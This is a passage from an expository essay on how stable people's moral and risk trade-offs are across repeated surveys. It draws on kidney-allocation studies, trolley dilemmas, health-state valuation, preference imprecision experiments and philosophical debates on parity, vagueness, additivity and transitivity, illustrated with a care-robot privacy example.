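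| Third hard one | 72% | 88% | 21% | 17% |

So in a hard comparison, a participant had roughly a one in five chance of choosing the other patient next time. Participants were much more consistent than chance, since two answers drawn at random from the whole group would differ 40 to 50 per cent of the time in these comparisons. In the larger study, deviations of 6 to 20 per cent correspond to reversal rates of 11 to 32 per cent, or somewhat less because some people deviate more often than others.

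Another problem with response stability is that it treats whichever answer a person gives more often as their usual one, so even someone who answers by tossing a coin will score above 50 per cent on average. Their expected score is 59 per cent after 20 presentations and 66 per cent after six, the number a participant with three sessions saw in the larger study. Comparing pairs of answers avoids this problem, because someone tossing a coin would change their answer in half of the pairs on average, however many answers they gave.

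### Dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). About half of the ratings changed. In 14 per cent of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, and in another 11 per cent it moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points out of a possible 6.

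A reversal rate of 14 per cent corresponds to a deviation of about 8 per cent. These verdicts were therefore more stable than the choices in the hard kidney comparisons, although both results can be summarised as "14 per cent". Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, which let undecided people choose the midpoint both times, whereas the kidney participants had to pick a patient.

The reversals were also spread across many participants. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing each verdict, 40 per cent of people would reverse none of the six, 40 per cent would reverse one and 16 per cent would reverse two. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 per cent. The instability in this study came mostly from many people changing an answer or two, so removing a few erratic participants would not have reduced it much.

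Psychologists more often report the correlation between the first and second answers. Here it averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings could be predicted exactly from the first. But a correlation can be a poor guide to how many verdicts change. In a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, the correlation was below average, at 0.61, yet only 8 per cent of verdicts reversed, the fewest of any dilemma. This is probably because most people condemned the surgeon both times, and when people hardly differ from one another, a few changes of verdict are enough to lower the correlation.

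Helzer and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). In their first study, people gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation was again 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe as a replication. But it was calculated from each person's average across the five dilemmas, and averaging reduces random error, so the single answers were probably less stable. In two further studies, 130 and 327 people made 32 judgments each across eight contexts, and the combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

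A standard formula shows how unsteady single answers can produce steady averages. If any two of a person's judgments correlate at r, the averages of two sets of n judgments correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

When single judgments correlate at only 0.3, averages of five correlate at 0.68 and averages of 32 correlate at 0.93. A psychologist can therefore use a long questionnaire to find out whether Clara is more willing than Doug to sacrifice one person for many, but the questionnaire doesn't make Clara's answer to one particular case reliable enough for a robot to act on.

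Some of the reversals might reflect good reasons, such as an argument that someone heard during the week. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session. People who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the usual odds of changing it again, whereas someone who had been persuaded should stick to the new verdict. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. Just under half of the participants said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between sessions, and 16 per cent said they had changed their minds as a result. Those 16 per cent accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in verdict.

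None of these tests is decisive, because people often misremember why they changed an answer and one of the questionnaires was unreliable. But together they suggest that reasons explain a minority of the changes. The artificiality of the dilemmas doesn't obviously explain the changes either, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found answers to the dilemmas about as stable as the moral judgments in two widely used questionnaires.

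### Why answers flip near the switching point

The logistic curve used to fit noisy answers explains why answers to hard cases are less stable than answers to easy ones. For a care-robot user whose switching point m is 8 per cent and whose slope k is 3 (a moderate amount of noise), the probability of asking for an alert is 1 / (1 + (8 / p)³), with p in per cent.

| Chance of injury | Asks for an alert | Departs from the usual answer | Reversal rate |
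|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 94% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The user's average deviation over the six cases is 10 per cent, so a researcher would report a response stability of 90 per cent. That average doesn't show that the user's answer is nearly certain at 1 and 50 per cent but close to a coin toss at 10 per cent. The figure also depends on which cases the researcher chooses. Adding cases at 0.1 and 90 per cent would raise it even though the user had not changed.

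In this example, the switching point never moves, but the chance that all six answers stay the same from one week to the next is only about a third. If the researcher repeats the series ten times and fits a curve to all 60 answers, the estimate of the switching point will fall between about 6.8 and 9.3 per cent two times in three. With a single series, that range widens to roughly 5 to 13 per cent, even if the researcher already knows k. Answers can therefore change even when the exchange rate is fixed, but the researcher needs many answers to estimate that rate well.

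Answers can also stay the same when a person's exchange rate changes. If the user's switching point doubled from 8 to 16 per cent, the answers at 1, 2 and 50 per cent would hardly change. Response stability of 99 per cent in easy cases is therefore no evidence that the exchange rate has stayed the same.

The kidney data fit this picture. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature and used those weights to score both patients. In the hard comparisons, people's answers were more stable when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Two other explanations fit the data less well. If haste caused the instability, people should have been more consistent when they took longer, but stability was 93 per cent over all the repeated comparisons and 92 per cent among answers that took at least nine seconds. The number of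 differences between the patients was not enough to confuse people either, since one of the easy comparisons differed in all five features, as the hard ones did, and answers to it were still 99 per cent stable.

A weakness of this analysis is that it used the same repeated answers in calculating both the stability and the scores. Keswani and colleagues avoided the overlap by estimating each person's weights only from comparisons asked once. They too found that answers were less stable when the scores were close. Stability was also lower among people who took more features into account, and slightly lower among those who deliberated longer.

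Measuring an exchange rate between values is difficult because a single answer is least reliable in the most informative cases.

### Whether the rule holds from session to session

Repeating six cases shows whether a person's answers change, but it can't show much about the rule behind them. Both kidney studies therefore also measured model stability. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the models from that person's two sessions predicted the same choice in a large set of new comparisons.

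In Study Two, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of comparisons on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. Even a perfectly consistent person's models could still disagree, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. To set a fairer standard than perfect agreement, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used the other features only to break ties. Models of this participant's sessions agreed on 89 per cent of comparisons.

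The small gap of about six points between "same person" and "different people" understates how consistent people are with themselves, because the two comparisons used different amounts of data. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, at least 300 answers and often 600, but fitted the models of the same person to single sessions of 60. The smaller samples make those models less accurate, so people look less consistent.

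The shortfall from 89 to 80 per cent is also ambiguous. Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that people change how they decide. But the 89 per cent comes from an invented participant who never made a mistake, so a person with fixed weights who wavered over close calls would also have fallen short of it.

Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence that rules drift. Their measure removes the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

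model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. In the data, stability declined as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but if people wavered at a constant rate, stability would not decline with time.

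To see how people's rules changed, the researchers split the 404 participants at the median of each measure, so half count as unstable on each measure by definition. They then estimated how many features each person relied on. A rule counts as simple if one feature almost entirely determines the person's answers, and as complex if several features determine them together.

| Group | People | Rule at the start | Change over the sessions |
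|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Simplest | Grew simpler |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | More complex than in the first group | Grew simpler |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Complex | Little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Most complex | Stayed complex, while the weights shifted |

People in the first two groups put more and more weight on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they believed, and their choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

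The last group is harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and how far these people's weights had shifted since the first session. But their index adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise, even if the weights end up back where they started. These people's weights did shift more than other people's. They could have kept changing their priorities, or their answers could have been so noisy that the estimated weights moved at random. They answered faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

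The difference between groups matters when training a program to predict a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80 per cent of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, did worse overall, but the gap between the two groups was only 5 points.

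Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Drift seems to add more error. When the researchers trained the network on a single session, its error rate for the least stable group rose with the number of questions between training and testing. The rise was clear for three of the four sessions they tried and borderline for the other.

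### Graded series asked twice

The kidney and dilemma studies repeat separate cases rather than a graded series, so they cannot directly show how far a switching point moves. Health economists have repeated whole graded series, using the time trade-off and the standard gamble.

Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, interviewed 162 people in China twice, two weeks apart. In the time trade-off, 59 per cent of the values were identical both times. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in values that comes from lasting differences rather than changes between interviews, was 0.96. It makes the answers look steadier than the 59 per cent does because it rises when the values cover a wide range, as they do when some health states are mild and others severe.

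The same people also made pairwise comparisons, and they reversed 24 per cent of their choices when asked again. That corresponds to a response stability of about 86 per cent if everyone deviated equally often. The hard kidney comparisons gave almost exactly the same figure.

The values matched 59 per cent of the time and the choices 76 per cent, but this difference does not show that graded series are less stable. Some pairwise choices will match by chance because there are only two possible answers. A time trade-off has many possible values, and a person who moves from 7 healthy years to 6.5 counts as having changed.

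Smaller studies have found less stability. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a standard gamble after three to four weeks, which gave 168 pairs of values. The average value changed by less than 0.01 on the scale from death to full health. But the intraclass correlation was only 0.67, so individuals' values must have moved in both directions and cancelled out. Six of the 21 people also changed their minds about which of two severe states was worse.

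Adolescents were even less consistent in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares how often pairs of participants kept their order when asked again with how often they swapped. For the time trade-off, tau was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the health state. A tau of 0.22 means the share of pairs that kept their order was only 22 percentage points higher than the share that swapped. The values for the standard gamble were similar, at 0.25 and 0.37.

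Reliability also varies with who is answering. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* repeated its time trade-off after 3 to 16 days and found moderate reliability overall but wide differences between groups, with substantial reliability among patients. Patients may have firmer views about outcomes they have had reason to think about. If so, studies that ask the public about kidney allocation may underestimate how stable a transplant doctor's answers would be.

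Group averages can also change. *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006) reports interviews in which a random sample of the population was asked three times in five weeks how much they would pay for a hypothetical treatment. Individual answers were acceptably reliable, but the average changed significantly between the first and second interviews. Random error alone would rarely produce such a change, so having answered before, or something about the weeks in between, probably shifted answers in one direction overall.

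The contrast between groups and individuals is sharpest in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). The study questioned 220 people in Germany twice, two weeks apart, using swing weights and pairwise comparisons instead of a graded series. Agreement between the two rounds on the pairwise comparisons was 0.64 after correcting for chance. If both options were equally popular, people repeated 82 per cent of their choices, which gives a reversal rate of 18 per cent and a typical deviation of about 10 per cent.

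The method also needs a number for each person that places their weights on the health scale. The intraclass correlation for that number was only 0.12, so a person's result in the first survey barely predicted their result in the second. Yet the group's average values were similar in both surveys. A health service that sets one value for everybody could therefore use either survey, but a doctor who wanted to follow one patient's values could reach quite different decisions depending on which survey they used.

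## Is there an exact switching point to find?

A patient whose answers differ from one survey to the next may still have an exact switching point, which a doctor could find by asking more questions and averaging the answers. But the patient may have worked out each answer on the spot, or may think that neither option is better within some range. Then there is no exact switching point, and averaging would produce a trade-off the patient has never held.

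### Three accounts of an unsteady answer

Economists usually assume that people have definite trade-offs. Charles Plott named one version of this view the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people may choose badly in an unfamiliar setting, but they find out what they prefer if they have practice, feedback and a reason to care. The care-robot user would have a true switching point, perhaps 8 per cent, and their answers would scatter less around it with practice.

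Many psychologists doubt that people have an exact switching point to find. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people can't know what they want in every situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. A user may care about both privacy and safety without ever having needed to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as they look, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", much as a preference may not exist until someone is asked for it.

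It is also possible that the user holds a range in which neither option seems better, such as the one from 3 to 9 per cent in which an earlier user could have gone either way. The three accounts lead to different expectations about a repeated series:

| | Definite trade-off, reported with noise | Answer constructed from cues | Range in which neither option is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same series again | Answers scatter around one point | Answers repeat if the cues do | Answers are firm outside the range and may vary inside it |
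| The series in a new form | The same point, apart from any bias in reporting | A different point | Possibly a different point, but inside the range |
| Practice and feedback | Less scatter | A habit may form, depending on the early cues | The range may remain |
| A slight improvement to one option near the switch | That option becomes slightly more popular | The effect depends on what the change brings to mind | Usually no effect |

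### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the user can't say whether silence or an alert is better when the chance of injury is 6 per cent. If the two were exactly equally good, any improvement to silence, however slight, should make it the better option. But suppose the chance of injury falls to 5.5 per cent, and the user still doesn't think silence is better than an alert, even though it is now safer. Then the two options weren't equally good at 6 per cent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

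A weakness of this argument is that a user with an exact switching point might not know where it is, and would then hesitate at both 6 and 5.5 per cent. Hesitation supports a range only if the user judges that neither option is better, rather than failing to work out which one is, and a single survey answer doesn't show which of these is happening.

If the user does have a range, the exchange rate is an interval, here from about 11 (1 / 0.09) to about 33 (1 / 0.03). Economists can represent such a person by a set of utility functions, each of which gives every option a numerical score. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) describes a version in which the person ranks one option at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on every function in the set. Here each rate from 11 to 33 gives one function. At 6 per cent, silence is as bad in expectation as 0.66 breaches at the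 lowest rate and 1.98 at the highest, while an alert always involves one breach. Silence is therefore better at the lowest rate and an alert is better at the highest, so the user cannot rank the two options.

Adding cases narrows the range that a list or a bisection produces, but here it would only locate the ends of the interval from 11 to 33 more precisely.

### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

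Philosophers disagree about how the options compare inside the range. Some hold that they are incomparable, so that no comparison between them is true. Ruth Chang argues that they are on a par, a fourth way for two options to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. In the robot case, her argument starts with a 50 per cent risk, where silence is plainly worse than an alert. The risk then falls in tiny steps to 6 per cent. Chang thinks no tiny step could make two comparable options incomparable, so silence and an alert must still be comparable at 6 per cent, even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

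John Broome thinks the range is vague. It can be neither true nor false that an alert is better at 6 per cent, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome compares each option in a chain, ordered from worst to best, with one fixed standard, much as a graded series does. Suppose there were a zone in which it is false that either option is better. If its upper edge were blurred, it would be false there that silence is better but unclear whether an alert is. Broome argues that the alert would then have the stronger claim and so be better, which contradicts the assumption that this is unclear. The zone would therefore need perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds this hard to believe and concludes that the whole zone is vague. Some critics deny that the option with the stronger claim must be better.

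The dispute affects what the user should do. If the options are incomparable, the user may have no basis for choosing. If the comparison between them is vague, the user could settle on a line, as legislators do when they set an age of adulthood. But people who fit any of these descriptions could give the same survey answers, so a graded series can't show which philosopher is right.

### No single step seems to matter

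Chang's critics object that her argument resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

A fine-grained series raises the same problem. Suppose the chance of injury rises from 1 to 50 per cent in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. Silence is right at 1 per cent, and a single step seems too small to make it wrong. But if no step makes it wrong, silence is still right after 490 steps, at 50 per cent, which the user rejects. The same reasoning, starting from an alert at 50 per cent and working down, would show that an alert is right at 1 per cent.

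One solution is to accept that a single step matters, so the user has an exact switching point, but nobody can know where it is. Another solution uses the set of acceptable exchange rates, from 11 to 33. Each rate has its own switching point, so some step matters on every rate, but no single step matters on all of them. The user can consistently believe that the right answer changes somewhere between 3 and 9 per cent and deny that it changes at 6.2 per cent.

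Replacing an exact switching point with an interval raises the same problem at each end of the interval. Nobody is sure about staying silent at 3.0 per cent and unsure at 3.1, so researchers who report an interval should not give its ends to a tenth of a percentage point.

When a series allows only "silence" and "alert" as answers, it can't show the range in which either would be acceptable. The user's answers differ at the two ends, so the user has to switch somewhere, and the switch will look as exact as the steps allow. The user could switch at 5 per cent or at 8 without making a mistake. The same user might stay with silence up to 9 per cent on a rising list, and with an alert down to 3 per cent on a falling one. The method of limits would average these to 6 per cent, which the user has no more reason to accept than 4 or 8.

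### Letting people say that they are unsure

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, gave people a graded series of choices and let them answer "not sure". They used 33 lotteries, one of which offered a 60 per cent chance of £35 and a 40 per cent chance of £17. Each lottery came with a list of sure sums that rose in 50-pence steps from the lottery's lowest prize to its highest. For each sum, participants marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also had to draw a line where they would switch if they had to choose. The researchers later picked one row of one list at random and paid each person according to their choice in that row.

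On average, 87 per cent of the 79 people in the analysis reported an unsure range for any given lottery. For the £35 lottery, the range was £3.73 wide on average, and people switched at about £24.76. Fourteen of the lotteries came up twice, with other tasks in between. The average width changed by only about 0.5 per cent, so the ranges weren't due only to inexperience. This is a weak test of Plott's hypothesis, though, because the session lasted only 90 minutes and nobody learned the result of a lottery until the end.

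Nobody was paid for reporting unsureness accurately, and some people may have used the middle column just because it was there. The widths of the unsure ranges also look like an effect of the list. As the two prizes moved apart, from £14 and £18 to £6 and £30, the average range grew from £1.00 to £6.55 but always took up 25 to 27 per cent of the list, so people may simply have marked about a quarter of the rows. That can't be the whole explanation, because on lists of equal length the share fell to about 15 per cent when one outcome was nearly certain. Wider ranges also went with less stable answers. When people valued a lottery twice, their switching point changed by about 11 pence more for each extra pound of unsureness, after allowing for the lottery's prizes and odds.

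The compulsory switching points were significantly below the middle of the range for 10 of the 33 lotteries and above it for one. People who had just said they were unsure still leaned one way when they had to choose, so averaging forced answers may not find the centre of a range.

### Paying to choose

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) offered 175 students in Dalian, China, a safer bet with a 70 per cent chance of ¥24 and a riskier one with a 25 per cent chance of ¥80. The students compared each bet with a series of sure sums. They could pay ¥0.10 to choose between the bet and the money themselves, or let a computer pick one at random for free.

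The fee makes it possible to test the small-improvement argument by experiment. Suppose a student values a bet at exactly ¥10 and the sure sum is y. Paying ¥0.10 to choose the sure sum gives y − 0.10, while the free random draw is worth (y + 10) / 2 on average. Paying for the sure sum is therefore better when y is above ¥10.20, and paying for the bet is better when y is below ¥9.80. A student with an exact value for the bet should take the free draw only when the sure sum is within ¥0.20 of that value, a band ¥0.40 wide.

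The actual bands averaged ¥1.35 for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the riskier one, about 8 and 24 per cent of the bets' average payouts. In a second set of comparisons, the students weighed the bets against lotteries instead of sure sums. Across all the tasks, 65 per cent of the students randomised at least twice in the same task. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence of a range, since a person can be exactly indifferent at only one value.

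These results are hard to explain by noise alone. A student who had a definite value but was unsure of it would still have a best guess, and should pay ¥0.10 to follow it when it favoured one option by several yuan. But some students may have randomised because they liked leaving the choice to chance, and those with a weaker desire for control did have wider bands. People also vary their answers when no fee is involved. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 71 per cent of participants gave different answers when they faced the same choice three times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated.

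### When the method changes the answer

In many experiments, a change of method moves people's answers in one direction. If people had only a range rather than an exact switching point, their answers might move about inside it, but there would be no obvious reason for them to move in a consistent direction. Slovic describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a small chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. People chose the two about equally often, but 87 per cent of those who chose the first bet then set a higher selling price on the second, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

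The usual explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, whereas people who choose focus more on the odds. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes, which aren't measured in money as prices are.

An even larger gap appears in a problem about road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The number they filled in is a stated switching point, so the stated switching points failed to predict the choices. In an earlier study, people adjusted pairs of options until they seemed equally good, then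 chose between them in a later session. They tended to take the option that was better on the more important feature, although they should have chosen at random if the options were equal.

In *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes proposed that preference reversals arise because people's preferences are imprecise. They later extended the idea to other departures from expected utility theory in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*. However, Cubitt and colleagues found little sign in their own data that imprecision explained such departures.

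Shi and colleagues used the same pair of bets as Butler and Loomes, in a different currency, and tested whether the bands of randomisation could account for the reversals. In their experiment, 43 per cent of students chose the safer bet but put at least as high a value on the riskier one, and only 5 per cent did the opposite. Simulated students with the same bands but no tendency to answer differently depending on the method reversed far less often, and their reversals were split much more evenly between the two directions. The bands also didn't reliably limit students' answers. Of the 96 students who had a band for at least one bet, 49 gave a value outside it in a separate task. The 119 students whose bands for the two bets didn't overlap should have had a clear favourite, but 60 of them switched between the bets when they faced the same choice nine times.

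### How people describe their own rules

All these experiments set money against money, or programmes against costs. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation to find out how people form rules for a moral choice. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and then explained their choices in three comparisons. Two of the comparisons came from the earlier kidney study in which people had often changed their answers.

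Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise weighted a feature unevenly. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients survive on dialysis for an average of five to ten years. One participant saw no moral difference between having one dependant and having two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Another gave the first 10 years gained more weight than the next 10. This participant chose a patient with a dependant who would gain 10 years over a patient with none who would gain 20, because 10 years might be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult.

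Many participants said giving each feature a weight came closest to how they decided, but they could rank the weights only roughly and couldn't put numbers on them. In hard cases, eight people based their choice on a single feature. One of them, who called the comparison "really difficult", chose based on years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness". Slovic's participants did the same when choosing between options they had made equal.

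One participant looked first at years of life, and at dependants only if the years were close. A rule like this can give an exact switching point without any exchange rate. Suppose "close" means a difference of no more than four years, and consider three invented patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Gina | 10 | 2 |
| Hugh | 13 | 1 |
| Iris | 16 | 0 |

The participant chooses Gina over Hugh and Hugh over Iris, because in both pairs the years are close and the first patient has more children. But the participant chooses Iris over Gina, who has six fewer years. The first two choices imply that a child is worth at least three years, and the last implies that two children are worth at most six. Only a value of exactly three years fits all three choices, but it would make the patients equal, and the participant firmly prefers one in each pair. A graded series would not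 reveal the problem. If one patient has one more child and the other's lead in years rises one year at a time, the participant switches cleanly between a lead of four years and a lead of five. With two more children, the switch comes at the same place, so the apparent value of a child is halved.

During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One first said that working hours after the transplant were irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that some people form their preferences while they deliberate. But the interviewers kept asking for reasons, which may have prompted some of the changes, and people can't always report how they decide.

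### Which account fits which questions

The case for definite trade-offs is strongest where people choose repeatedly and experience the consequences. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This evidence is ambiguous, because penalties can teach people to give consistent answers that may still depend on an arbitrary starting point. A care-robot user who has lived through several false alarms may know what an intrusion is like, but a patient considering gene therapy will probably decide only once, with no earlier choice to learn from.

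For unfamiliar choices, combining the range and construction accounts fits the evidence better than either does alone. People's basic values rule out some answers. In the repeated kidney study, almost everyone gave the same answer each time when one patient was far ahead, and the lottery ranges stayed the same width when people stated them again. Where those values allow more than one answer, the form of the question seems to determine which one people give, by drawing their attention to a price, a probability or the most important feature. It sometimes also changes answers outside the range where people say they are unsure.

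The evidence for ranges is strongest for gambles, where every option has a value in money and an exact trade-off should be easiest to find. People are unlikely to be more precise about privacy and injury, but the kidney interviews are too few, and rely too heavily on self-report, to show how wide a moral range is. A researcher could learn more by adding an "unsure" answer to the care-robot series and repeating it after the user has lived with the robot for some months. If the unsure range shrank towards the same point from every starting level, the user would probably have been discovering a preference. If the point varied with the starting level, the questions would have helped to create the preference.

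## Does a trade-off found in one series hold for other cases and for real choices?

Suppose that a user of the care robot switches at an 8 per cent chance of injury in every repeated series. The user then judges the injury to be 12.5 times as bad as the breach of privacy, at least in the falls that the researcher described. But the robot will also have to act when the user has given it different instructions, and its messages will go to a real family.

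### Kagan's objection to matched cases

Moral philosophers often argue from two cases that are alike in every respect but one. James Rachels used such a pair to compare killing with letting die. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man, who came to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

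Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalising from one pair of cases to all others. This would be safe if each factor counted a fixed amount for or against an act and the total decided the verdict, because a factor would then make the same difference everywhere. But factors can combine in other ways. If one multiplies another, it makes no difference when the other is zero, however much it matters elsewhere. Killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than failing to warn him of a pit, but it doesn't follow that killing a bystander is no worse than failing to warn one. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces this worry to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife and fork together are far more useful than either alone.

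Now suppose the care-robot user refuses, in writing, to let the robot contact the family. A second series puts the switching point at 40 per cent. If the injury is as bad as before, sending the alert must now be as bad as 0.40 × 12.5 = 5 ordinary breaches. There are at least two possible reasons. Overriding a written refusal may be a separate wrong, as bad as four breaches whatever the message reveals. Or the refusal may make the breach itself five times as bad. The two explanations predict different switching points when the robot sends a different message:

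| Message to the family | Badness without a refusal, in ordinary breaches | Switching point without a refusal | With a refusal, if it adds four breaches | With a refusal, if it multiplies the breach by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please ring" | 0.25 | 2% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary alert | 1 | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| Live video | 3 | 24% | 56% | never |

The last entry is "never" because the chance of injury would have to reach 120 per cent. Both explanations fit the researcher's two series, which used only the ordinary alert. Adding more levels of risk would not help to tell the explanations apart.

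### What one varied quantity cannot show

A regression makes the problem easier to see. Let p be the chance of injury as a fraction, m the badness of the message in ordinary breaches, and w a number that is 1 if the user has refused in writing and 0 otherwise. The case for an alert is

v = 12.5p − m − c × w − d × m × w,

and the user switches where v is zero. The number c is the fixed cost of overriding a refusal. The number d is the interaction, or how much a refusal adds to the badness of each breach. The first explanation sets c at 4 and d at 0, and the second sets c at 0 and d at 4. In a series that uses only the ordinary alert, m is always 1, so the last two terms combine into (c + d) × w. The researcher can learn that c + d is 4 but not how to divide it. If nobody in the study has refused in writing, w is always 0 and the series contains no information about either number.

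To estimate c and d separately, the researcher has to vary the message and the refusal in combination, which takes at least four series. With four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many answers. Ten yes-or-no factors have 45 possible interactions between pairs, and most studies can test only a few.

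Some interactions depend on the scale. If a refusal multiplies every breach by five, the logarithm of the switching point rises by the same amount for every message, and the interaction disappears. But rescaling cannot remove a change of direction. A message to the family normally counts against an alert, but it might count in favour if the user had just asked the robot to get them to visit. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral factors can reverse in this way. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine illustrates the opposing view with adultery, where a broken promise always makes the story worse, whatever else is true.

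### In defence of matched cases

Matched cases can be useful even if a factor doesn't make the same difference everywhere. If two well-matched cases get different verdicts, the factor that differs between them matters in at least one context, which is often all a philosopher needs to show. Frances Kamm, who relies heavily on such pairs, accepts that a factor's effect can depend on its context, so she tests it in many contexts.

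The robot could also still add up the considerations but let their weights vary from case to case. A written refusal, for example, might change how much weight it gives a breach. A matched pair would then measure a real weight, but only for cases with the same background. The war study fits this account, because the estimated weight given to civilians depended on which group had consented.

A more ambitious defence is that interactions appear because the factors are described too crudely. "A breach of privacy" may count differently from case to case because it covers several things, while "revealing something the user has forbidden the robot to reveal" may count the same in every case. This explanation is sometimes right, and it can suggest a better survey question. But each finer description needs its own series, and anyone who redescribes the factor after every counterexample can't predict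 the next case.

These replies justify using matched cases to find out which factors matter, but they give much less support for applying a figure such as 12.5 to a case with a different background.

### A chain of small improvements

Researchers could avoid asking about every pair of harms by multiplying exchange rates. If an injury is as bad as 12.5 breaches, and a breach is as bad as 4 false alarms, then an injury should be as bad as 50 false alarms. This inference relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin challenged the principle with what are now called spectrum arguments.

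In one hypothetical series with twenty grades of pain, a person who could live for billions of years starts with a mild headache that lasts 2.3 billion years. Each step makes the pain slightly worse but cuts its length by two-thirds, which seems an improvement. After nineteen steps, the person suffers torture for two years. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the torture is better than the headache, but many people are convinced that it is worse.

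Rachels and, more cautiously, Temkin respond by giving up transitivity. On this view, what matters can depend on which two cases are being compared, so length can decide between neighbouring cases even though intensity decides between the two ends. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a related puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which extra people exist whose lives are worth living but worse than everyone else's. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature, yet denies that it makes the outcome worse than the one without the extra people. One objection to giving up transitivity is that someone who prefers each step might pay a little for all nineteen, then pay again to swap the torture for the original headache, and end up where they started with less money.

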